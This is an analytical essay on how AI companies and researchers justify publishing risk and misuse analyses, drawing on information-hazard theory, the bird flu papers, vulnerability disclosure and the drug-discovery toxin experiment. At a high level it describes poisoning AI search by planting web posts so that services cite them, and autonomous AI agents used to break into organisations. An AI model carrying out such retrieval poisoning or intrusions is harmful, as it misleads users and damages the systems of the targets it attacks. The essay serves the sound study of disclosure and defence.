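# Publishing analyses of AI misuse and ethical risks: how developers justify it

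## What is published about AI risks, and how publication can do harm

AI companies and researchers regularly publish accounts of how AI systems could do harm, either because people misuse them or because they go wrong on their own. An account precise enough to help an engineer repair a weakness may also help a criminal exploit it. Publishers know this, and some briefly explain why they went ahead. Common reasons are that attackers already have the information, that defenders will benefit more than attackers, and that the public or governments need to see the evidence. Publishers who give reasons often take a precaution too, such as leaving out detail, waiting for a fix, or withholding the model itself.

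### Four kinds of publication

The most formal kind is the system card, a developer's report on a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published one for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 240 pages and covers tests of the model's hacking skills and of whether it could help someone produce biological or chemical weapons, along with a long assessment of whether it behaves as its makers intend. The company also admits that it discovered late in its testing that oversights had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

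Threat reports describe past attempts to misuse a developer's models and what the developer did about them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm that include influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. OpenAI had been publishing similar reports for two years when its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) came out in February. OpenAI concluded from its cases that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models in one operation.

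Outside researchers also publish demonstrations of weaknesses in systems that people already use. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked at AI search, meaning services such as Perplexity or ChatGPT Search that answer questions in prose and cite web pages. They invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and wrote about it from ordinary accounts on public sites. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 services they tested were citing the posts.

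Another kind of publication is the ethical or social risk analysis, which may involve no experiment. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) discuss AI agents that break into computer systems to test their security. They ask whether the person who started the agent, the maker of the tool, or the company that trained the underlying model is responsible for damage when the agent picks its own actions. The essay contains no procedure to copy, but its judgement that attackers have the short-term advantage is also information.

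### Publishing an analysis and releasing a model

Publishing an analysis of a model's risks and releasing the model are separate decisions, though people often confuse them. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card without releasing the model for general use, which it had never done before. It gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and its terms limit them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic restricted access because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

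OpenAI also published its analysis, but it released the model rather than withholding it. Its *Safety overview* (2026), from September, announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra together with a system card, although Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own risk framework. OpenAI responded to the danger by strengthening the protections around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, covered a single model that the company released in two forms with different safeguards.

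The risks differ as well. A trained model does work for its user, while a reader needs skill to act on what a document says. But a company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, and nobody can recall a published document. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, guidance from Partnership on AI, a body that brings AI organisations together, makes a similar distinction. A researcher can share an insight and withhold the trained model, or release the model without explaining how to train one. A good reason for one decision may therefore not justify the other. For example, if attackers already know about a flaw, that is a reason to discuss it, but it does not show that they already have a tool that exploits it.

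### How true information does harm

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. So many things qualify that the label doesn't distinguish much. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that biology has no clear line between information that could only do harm and information that is safe to spread. Even a discovery about how a common medicine works could help someone who wants to make that medicine ineffective.

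A more useful question is how much danger a piece of information adds. The usual term is uplift, meaning how much the information, or a model, improves someone's ability to do harm compared with what they could do without it. The measured uplift depends on the baseline. For biological weapons, Anthropic measured the uplift from Mythos Preview against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A comparison with the tools of 2026 would presumably have shown a smaller uplift from the same model. Either baseline is valid. The 2023 baseline tracks how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, while a 2026 baseline would isolate what a single release adds.

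An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who left out false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. His *Information Hazards* (2011) sorts the hazards into a long typology but does not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Three of these types matter most for publications about AI.

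A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. Once the world had seen a nuclear bomb work, any capable state knew that trying to build one would not be wasted effort, and could work out the details itself. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the data are already public. Someone who wants to do damage has many options, most of them poor, and an expert who says which one worries him does part of the attacker's search. Bostrom infers that the more effectively defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary.

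A publisher can deal with a data hazard fairly well by cutting the code or the sequence. Editing does little about an idea hazard when the paper's title states the result, and an attention hazard probably grows with the fame of whoever is publishing. How much this matters depends on whether people who want to cause harm lack ideas or resources, which Partnership on AI poses as an open question. If they mostly lack money, equipment and skill, a bare idea does not help them much.

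Secrecy has risks too. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues offer two more serious cases, neither of which involved leaked instructions for making a weapon. By their account, the public repudiation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols signalled to Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. They give each case about half a sentence, and motives are hard to establish, so I would not rely much on either.

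### The bird flu papers

AI researchers and others who debate what to publish have borrowed from two fields that had the argument earlier. In biology, the best-known case concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. Two virologists, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier presented his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Later that year, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, considered both manuscripts.

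The board could only make recommendations because it had no legal authority over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 all 23 members voted to ask the journals *Science* and *Nature* to cut key details and give them only to researchers who needed them. According to the National Institutes of Health, which had funded the work, the board worried that the details might let someone who wished to do harm repeat the experiments (NIH, 2012). In Bostrom's terms, that is a data hazard. Fouchier had already announced the idea in Malta, and the row over his paper was drawing more attention to it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

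At a February meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. At the end of March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, backing full publication of Kawaoka's unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The official reasons, given by NIH director Francis Collins (2012) in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, were that the findings were directly useful for flu surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse.

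Ken Berns, a molecular geneticist on the board, added a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). He said the board had found no good international mechanism for passing the cut details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. The two explanations can both be true. If Collins's reasons decided the matter, the board had overestimated the danger in its first vote. But if Berns's reason did, the board may have been right about the danger and chosen full publication because it had no workable way to publish only in part. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues thought the arguments for and against publishing were still largely unresolved.

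### From full to coordinated disclosure

Computer security moved from secrecy toward disclosure. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security writer Bruce Schneier explains that a software flaw hurts users far more than the company that sold the program, so the company treats it mainly as a public relations problem. Researchers at first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened legal action. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and companies called the flaws theoretical. Companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published all the details, a practice called full disclosure. This led to a compromise called "responsible disclosure", in which the finder gives the company time to fix the flaw before publishing. Schneier liked the compromise, but he thought it worked only as long as full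 disclosure remained a threat.

Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) kept most of that procedure but replaced the word "responsible", hoping to end a stale quarrel. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor or a coordinator, and details are published once the vendor has had a chance to offer a tested fix, or sooner if attacks are already under way. How long the finder should wait is disputed. Microsoft argued from ten years of experience that exploitation becomes significantly more likely once details are public, but it gave no figures, and it was one of the large vendors whose costs Schneier had in mind. Both accounts come from parties to the quarrel, but they are broadly compatible, because publication can make an attack more likely in the short term and also be the reason vendors write patches.

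Neither tradition carries over easily to AI. Coordination needs someone to notify, and Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, where the weakness is in human eyesight and there is no company to tell. In biology, Happe and colleagues observe, a laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits abuse even when the knowledge is public, whereas an off-the-shelf language model costs very little to run.

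### Openness and prudence

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, examined this question for AI shortly after OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. They begin with the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. Its principles commit supporters both to restricting access when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety, and to keeping AI research open and accessible to all.

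Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disagreement about openness in AI research comes down to specific beliefs, though some people value openness so highly that no evidence would move them. People differ about the risks of open research and of closed research, which can concentrate power in a few wealthy groups and nations. They differ about whether holding back works, since another group may publish the same thing anyway, though even a delay can give people time to build defences. They also differ about whether far more dangerous systems are coming soon, in which case careful habits are worth forming early. This last disagreement has become outdated the fastest, since by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both describing models that find unknown software flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

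The two authors also split the release decision into what to publish, when, and to whom, which gives researchers options between full publication and silence. They note that few researchers choose the most open option even by default, because papers often come without the data, models and code needed to repeat the work. They leave open when any particular piece of research should be published, and want the field to build processes for deciding this.

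### One justification, piece by piece

In a one-paragraph dual-use statement, Liu and colleagues concede that malicious actors could repurpose the method in their AI search study, especially the identification of high-value targets and the measurements of what gets a post cited. They give three reasons for publishing anyway, then promise to withhold some material. The reasons and the promise rest on different facts, so any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

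Liu and colleagues first argue that the threat is already commercial. They surveyed 13 firms that sell visibility in AI answers and hired a vendor themselves. For $14, it published 13 posts about an invented research topic in under half an hour, and within the next hour the Chinese service Doubao was citing one of them. This is good evidence that somebody sells the service and that it worked once, though they acknowledge that one purchase gives no success rate for the market. The survey is weaker evidence because it relies on what firms advertise. Only a minority of the firms offer to plant posts across several sites, which is the service closest to the threat in question. Liu and colleagues count 3 such firms in their text and 6 in their table. Besides showing that placements are for sale, they publish a comparison, across ten services, of where placements are likely to work. If the vendors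 have nothing as good, attackers do gain something new from the paper, even though they can already buy placements.

The claim that defenders gain more rests on two arguments. The first repeats the commercial argument that manipulators can already buy or observe the know-how. The second is that defenders need the numbers to set priorities, but this can fail even if the first holds, because numbers only help defenders who can act on them. Liu and colleagues describe their own proposed defences as "unevaluated design considerations". They reported their findings to all ten search services, and six acknowledged the report and said they would consider it in future work, but Liu and colleagues record no fix. The weakness also involves two groups of companies, since search services choose what to cite and publishing sites decide who may post. The gain to defenders is therefore still a prediction,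 though it may prove correct.

The third reason is that withholding the measurements would leave researchers, platform developers and policymakers unable to judge how serious the problem is. This argument hardly depends on attackers and would hold even if nobody sold the service, so it doesn't show that withholding the measurements would do more harm than publishing them. The search companies had already received the findings privately, which leaves only researchers and policymakers. An official who wants to know how serious the problem is can learn a good deal from "8 of 10 services within seven days" and has little use for a ranking of sites, so the argument may justify a less detailed paper than the one published.

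Liu and colleagues promise not to release their templates for generating posts, or other tools that would directly make misuse easier. This reduces the harm of publishing but gives no reason to publish. It also deals with only part of the data hazard, because the paper still includes the targets and the measured effects, which they themselves singled out as open to abuse. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the commercial argument that manipulators can already buy the know-how, since withholding the templates would hinder them much only if the market does not supply everything they need. It might hinder somebody who wanted to run the scheme on a large scale, but at $14 a purchase, it is hard to see who else it would stop.

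## The argument that the information is already available

Publishers who say that attackers already have the information, or soon will, argue that publishing it gives attackers little extra help. They conclude that because the added harm is small, even a modest benefit is enough to justify publishing.

The claim that attackers already have the information depends on whether they would have obtained it without the publication, and how soon. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) calls this "counterfactual possession" and applies it to defenders as well as attackers. Its example is state-run disinformation. Research on text generation helps a government only if that government has no researchers who could have done the work themselves, and outsiders often can't tell whether it does. Facebook, on the defending side, has plenty of AI researchers of its own. Considering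 defenders too creates a problem for the argument, because publishing information that everybody already has does little harm but also little good, so the publisher needs attackers to know something that defenders or the public don't.

Even if publication adds only a small risk of harm, a modest benefit may not be enough to justify it, because the worst case could be very bad. A one-in-a-million increase in the chance of an event that would kill 100 million people means 100 more deaths on average. Lewis and colleagues make a similar point with a 2001 paper by Australian researchers, whose altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, raising fears that somebody could do the same with smallpox. Lewis and colleagues think disclosure may need a stronger justification when the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

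Small harms also add up, so the literature as a whole can become a convenient guide to misuse even if each paper adds almost nothing. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately leaves out citations to dangerous work that is already public, on the grounds that each link makes the details a little easier to reach.

### Four meanings of "available"

People say "already available" about four situations. The information may be public in a form an attacker could use. It may be public but scattered across sources that nobody has put together. It may be unpublished, but any expert who thought to look could find it. Or it may be something that others are certain to rediscover within a known time.

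The argument holds as it stands only when the information is both public and usable. The claim that experts could rediscover something offers some reassurance about hostile states but little about amateurs. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the worry is a few highly sophisticated attackers, an easily discovered hazard is fairly safe to share, since those attackers probably know it or will soon find it. With many unskilled attackers, finding the same insight may be the step that most of them could never manage alone.

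The claim that others will rediscover a result by a known date is stronger, but authors rarely have the evidence for it. It would hold if, for example, a rival group had already scheduled a talk on the same result. Publishing first would then bring forward harm that was coming anyway, and the added harm would be whatever attackers did before the talk.

Without that sort of evidence, "someone else will publish" is a guess about other people's behaviour, whereas anyone can check whether something is already published. The guess is sometimes right, as when outsiders replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. But others who make the same discovery may also keep quiet. Lewis and colleagues mention stories that circulated after the mousepox paper about researchers who got an alarming result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. These stories are weak evidence, but they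 are about the people whose behaviour is being guessed at. The guess can also be self-fulfilling, if several groups would each have stayed silent but one publishes because it expects the others to.

A result's predictability does not always favour publishing it. Another group at the Australian researchers' institution thought the mousepox result was predictable and concluded that nobody should have attempted the experiment.

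### How public material can still give uplift

Many harmful projects need several pieces of information. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to reveal, because it saves the attacker the most work. An article that only gathers public facts can still supply that piece if the hard part was seeing which facts belong together.

Checking public claims is also valuable, because some of them are wrong. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, their tests contradicted the finding about antitoxins. Until then, anyone who relied on the published record was mistaken about how dangerous the toxin was. An attacker who collects claims from the open literature also risks relying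 on false ones, and if a careful paper tests ten of them and reports which two are correct, he no longer has to test them himself. Likewise, small models' ability to reproduce findings that Anthropic has already published from Mythos Preview does not show that anyone using those models would have known where to look.

Even when information is already on the internet, a source that simplifies it can give real uplift, because having information is different from being able to use it. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude 4 Opus for help with biological threats. The information was already accessible, but the models improved troubleshooting and helped users acquire tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. Lack of this knowledge had held non-experts back.

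### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. Marginal risk is the extra risk of misuse that such a model brings compared with closed models or existing technology, such as web search.

Their assessment has six steps:

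1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of that risk exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what the model adds.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The same steps work for a document if one asks what a reader could do with it but not with a search engine.

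Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say these six are insufficient on their own to show that open models increase the risk, though this does not make them wrong. A publisher who claims that the risk is low should meet the same standard, and arguing that the information is already public takes the analysis only as far as its second step.

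They also worked through two cases of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for automated tools that search software for flaws, because such tools had existed for years and defenders used them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, even though people had long made such images in Photoshop, because open models could be adapted to depict a specific person and were much easier for non-experts to use.

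The 2024 result on software flaws can no longer be treated as current. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws by itself. Mythos Preview is a closed model, so it does not refute the 2024 result, which was about open models.

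*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting held at Columbia soon afterwards, summarises the framework's six steps. It also reports the main advice of an earlier policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, which was to compare the risk of open models with that of closed models or earlier technology. The evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude 4 Opus are the kind of evidence that the fourth step calls for, although both models are closed.

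The choice of baseline remains a weak point. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including a more restricted release of the same model. If developers compare each release only with the one before, a series of small increases will never show a large marginal risk, even if the total risk becomes large. Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline for biological weapons avoids this problem. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or consider the downsides of not releasing. Developers can use it to test whether a publication adds little uplift, but not to show that a small benefit is enough to justify publishing.

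### The drug-discovery experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited it to a conference to explain how someone could misuse such tools. Nobody at the company had considered this before. Fabio Urbina, a scientist there, changed the company's commercial program, which normally avoids toxic molecules, to look for them instead.

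The program produced about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic. The company did not make or test any of them. Urbina, chief executive Sean Ekins and two co-authors described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

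Urbina told The Verge that he and his colleagues had gone back and forth about publishing. They had found nobody discussing the danger in the literature and did not want to give bad actors the idea, but they decided to "get ahead of this". He reasoned that if they could do it, some adversary was probably already thinking about it or would later, when the technology was better. The ingredients were free, and he guessed that somebody with programming and machine-learning skills could build something similar in "a good weekend of work". Ekins said much the same in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), adding that other people might already have done it.

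These are claims that the material was public but scattered, and that a competent person could put it together. Neither man pointed to anyone who had. The lack of discussion in the literature was a good reason to raise the alarm, but it also suggests that the idea had not spread far. Even a company that worked on toxicity every day had missed it. But Urbina told Chemistry World that once he and his colleagues started talking about it, they saw how to do it within five minutes, so a hostile government's chemists have probably had the same idea.

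The authors withheld the list of molecules and some details of the method, which they made available during peer review. According to slides by Ekins in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Spiez approved the text before submission, the editor and reviewers then cut more than the authors had, and publication took five months. When White House officials later asked for the data, Ekins refused, as he had refused other scientists. The list stayed encrypted on a computer with no internet connection. He told Radiolab that chemists with the list would look for the molecules easiest to make.

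Urbina estimates that withholding the list delays a skilled imitator by only about a weekend. Withholding it is a bigger obstacle for a capable chemist who knows no machine learning, and Ekins seems to have had such a person in mind.

Some critics thought the paper contained nothing new to experts. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) wrote that just about anyone who had done computational drug design knew that the models could be reversed in this way. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at Cambridge, told Chemistry World that it should have been a natural "red team" experiment, a deliberate search for ways to misuse one's own system. He was surprised by how much it shocked the drug-discovery community. If so, the paper gave specialists in misuse very little new information but made drug developers aware of something they had failed to consider, and the availability argument needs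 both to be true.

Others doubted the danger for reasons unrelated to availability. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Radiolab that identifying a molecule is far from producing a weapon, and that scientists have often failed even to modify known agents. Von Csefalvay added that existing chemical weapons are lethal enough already. If they are right, the paper did little harm, but its warning was also less useful. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American that regulation could be premature, and von Csefalvay feared rules that would hamper research without stopping anyone. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins disagreed, saying that generating candidates so quickly could still help someone make weapons faster.

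According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, but not that the new molecules were toxic. Headlines had conflated the two claims. The review's reading seems the fairest, and it implies that what was "already available" in 2022 was only a way to generate candidates, many of them possibly useless.

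The availability of the information has no bearing on whether the company should have run the experiment. Ekins credits publication with increasing engagement on dual use, yet in his slides he asks, "should it have even happened?" In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans objects that the company noticed the risk only after it had a product, and only because of a chance invitation. He wants such warnings to come at the start of the design process.

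### Faster rediscovery

Urbina expected the tools to improve, and they have. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, from June 2026, describes biological models that increasingly predict results that once required animal experiments. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, from July 2026, describes machine learning in chemistry as open to anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge. It is hard to say how much faster this makes rediscovery, but a 2022 estimate of the time needed is probably too long now.

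The sooner attackers would rediscover a result on their own, the more reason there is to publish it soon. If they will have it in three months anyway, secrecy protects people for three months at most. Each week of delay also takes preparation time from defenders who would first learn of the danger from the paper.

Better models can also be a reason to delay publication until defences exist. Attackers have these models too, and may need less time than before to turn a vague description into a working attack, so publishing earlier leaves people exposed almost at once. If the people who can repair the weakness already know about it and need one month, a publisher who expects rediscovery in three months should wait. If they need a year, attackers will probably find the weakness first, and waiting for the repair would leave everyone else without a warning.

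## The argument that defenders gain more than attackers

Some publishers accept that their analysis will help attackers but argue that it will help defenders more. Unlike the argument from availability, this one can justify publishing a discovery that no attacker has made. It fails if defenders can't use what they learn.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, set out what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They compare only the deliberate misuse a publication enables with the misuse it helps prevent. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a publication could enable more misuse than it prevents and still be worthwhile.

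### What determines who gains

A publication helps attackers only if they lacked the information and can use it. To assess the first condition, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers could make the discovery themselves and how readily they would then share it with each other. They think researchers should disregard the claim that another group will soon publish the same result, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

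Whether attackers can use the information depends partly on whether they read and understand research, and partly on what else they need. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without a lot of money and further knowledge. Even purely defensive research can help attackers, since they can learn what to avoid from the design of a detection system.

Publication most helps attackers of middling ability, who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what is published. A scientific insight mainly helps very capable attackers, who can build the rest themselves. Working code helps much less capable ones, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train it.

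Defenders, too, gain only if they lacked the information and can use it. Raising the alarm achieves little when a technology has one misuse that everyone has already thought of. It achieves more if it gets more people working on a solution, but an effective solution also has to be possible. Engineers can fix a superficial flaw, but a deeper weakness may be inseparable from how the system works, and some attacks overwhelm any defence.

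The solution then has to reach the people at risk. A website's owner can protect every visitor at once by changing the site's code. But when a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and hotels in 2003, the only complete remedy was for each building to give up its master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal.

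1960s research on uranium enrichment is a more extreme example, because there is no adequate defence against a nuclear bomb and a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build better defences.

Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to assess the line of work a paper belongs to, not just the paper. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, some people objected that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation. Later models soon became easier to steer.

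### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A value of 1 represents the harm that would occur if every attacker had and could use the information and no defender responded.

Added harm = share of attackers who lacked the information × share of them able to use it = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

Averted harm = share of defenders who learn of it × share with a fix × share who apply it in time = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36

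On these numbers, publication prevents more than three times as much harm as it adds. If a fix exists for only a tenth of defenders, averted harm falls to 0.04 and the conclusion reverses. The break-even point is a fix for a quarter of them. Changing either of two other numbers also reverses the result:

| Change to the example | Added harm | Averted harm | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
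| None | 0.10 | 0.36 | Less harm |
| A fix exists for a tenth of defenders | 0.10 | 0.04 | More harm |
| A tenth of defenders apply the fix in time | 0.10 | 0.07 | More harm |
| Four-fifths of attackers lacked the information | 0.40 | 0.36 | More harm |

Simple subtraction overstates the benefit of publication, because a defence can only prevent attacks that would otherwise have happened. In the example, 80% of attackers already have the information. If half of them can use it, the harm before publication is 0.40. Publication raises this to 0.50 but protects 36% of the targets, which reduces the harm to 0.32. The improvement is 0.08, not the 0.26 given by simple subtraction, and the break-even point rises to half of defenders having a fix.

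The calculation also counts all attackers equally, although one competent group may do more damage than a thousand amateurs. It is mainly useful for making publishers state which number their claim depends on. The argument that "defenders need to know," for example, supports only the 0.8 figure.

### Why the habits of software security transfer badly

In 2019 both sides of the dispute over GPT-2 borrowed from software security. OpenAI called its staged release, publishing larger versions of the model step by step, an experiment in "responsible disclosure". A team at the University of Washington, which built a fake-news generator called Grover and published the code, made the standard arguments for openness: that attackers could easily build their own model, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that secrecy was a poor form of security. One of the students who replicated GPT-2 complained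 that OpenAI was waiting several months when software researchers often waited about one month.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such arguments often work for software. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw without help, since finding a bug is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

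AI misuse more often exploits the way people deal with each other. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people identify each other by voice. That habit is useful, and nobody can patch it. Researchers sometimes reply that they can warn the public, but people who learn to distrust what they read and hear may also stop believing true things.

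Another common reply is that publishing a model helps others build detectors for its output. Grover's makers found that once their detector had filtered out the fakes it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch, which is a reason not to give the detector to everyone. Detectors can also be impractical to use. A system for detecting synthetic voices might have to monitor telephone calls, and it would sometimes flag honest callers.

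Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. They wrote when people worried mainly about fake text, images and voices. AI models now also find software flaws, which developers can patch. Happe and colleagues say Mozilla reported 423 security fixes in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

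Publishing an AI agent that attacks software is still different from publishing a flaw. As Happe and colleagues point out, someone who writes a tool to exploit one flaw can hold it back until the vendor has a patch. A general-purpose agent looks for whatever weaknesses its target has, so its author has no particular flaw to report to a vendor and no patch to wait for before publishing.

### Whether disclosure speeds up patches

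Even for software, the claim that defenders gain from disclosure needs evidence. Ashish Arora and three colleagues estimated that public disclosure of a flaw made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

The effect is not obvious in the raw data. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted data shared by Arora's group on flaws recorded in the US National Vulnerability Database from 2001 to 2003. Its simple comparison went against the popular belief that vendors fix flaws faster when they are made public. This does not refute the estimate, because flaws that people announce publicly may differ from those they report privately. For example, if people report the most serious flaws privately, vendors will fix those sooner regardless of the effect of publicity. A statistical model can adjust for severity, but probably not for every such difference.

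A later study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, criminals gained a critical head start when someone published exploit code (a working program that uses the flaw) before a patch existed. Publishing the code early did not make companies treat the flaw as more urgent.

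The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Arora's group measured how quickly vendors wrote patches after a flaw became public, while the later study was about exploit code and the security of corporate networks. A public description may push a vendor to write a patch, even if a public exploit does little to make the vendor's customers install it. In that case, most of the benefit to defenders comes from the description, and the exploit mainly helps attackers.

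### Whether disclosure increases attacks

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared attacks on flaws that finders had disclosed to everyone immediately with attacks on flaws first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems raise an alert when network traffic matches the pattern of a known attack.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) found that full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets. The total number of attacks stayed about the same because they started and ended sooner. An earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found a slight fall in the total.

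In a summary for LSE, the two researchers suggest that attackers gave up earlier because full disclosure also sped up countermeasures. They do not conclude that private reporting is better, but they warn that poorer and less sophisticated groups may bear more of the burden of disclosure.

An alert records an attempted attack, whether or not it succeeds, and attempts are more likely to succeed before anyone has a patch. The same number of attempts could therefore cause more break-ins if they came earlier. The 960 firms all had intrusion detection, so they were probably better protected than a typical small business.

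The data are also old. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) appears to use the same set of alerts, which it dates to 2006 and 2007. It found evidence that markets in which companies pay for newly found flaws can be effective, judging them by the likelihood, speed and volume of attacks. A publisher who considers only volume would miss the main harm from full disclosure reported in the later work.

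Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. Happe and colleagues report that the number of published flaws in March and April 2026 was the highest since the main catalogue began in 1999. If the earlier pattern still holds, full disclosure is riskier now than when Mitra and Ransbotham studied it.

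### Published AI attack tools

The strongest recent evidence concerns working tools. Several free programs now direct AI agents to plan a break-in, try possible ways in, and change tactics when something fails. Security teams use them to test their own defences (TechSpot, *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool*, 2026), and criminals and state-backed groups have adopted them too.

In November 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had used one of these tools, Artex, against organisations worldwide. Sabin (2026) reports in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. The security company CrowdStrike saw one group use Artex against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Another security company, Palo Alto Networks, linked a similar tool, Cairn, to 25 operations against at least 19 organisations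 in August and September.

Installation counts are weaker evidence of crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads* describes a public tool that worried security analysts, but a download does not show how the tool was used. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for security problems, found about 4,200 exposed installations of such tools on 23 November 2026. According to its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), just over 80 addresses running them had sent traffic to its decoy computers in the preceding two weeks. The rest may have been harmless, or may have been attacking chosen targets without touching a decoy.

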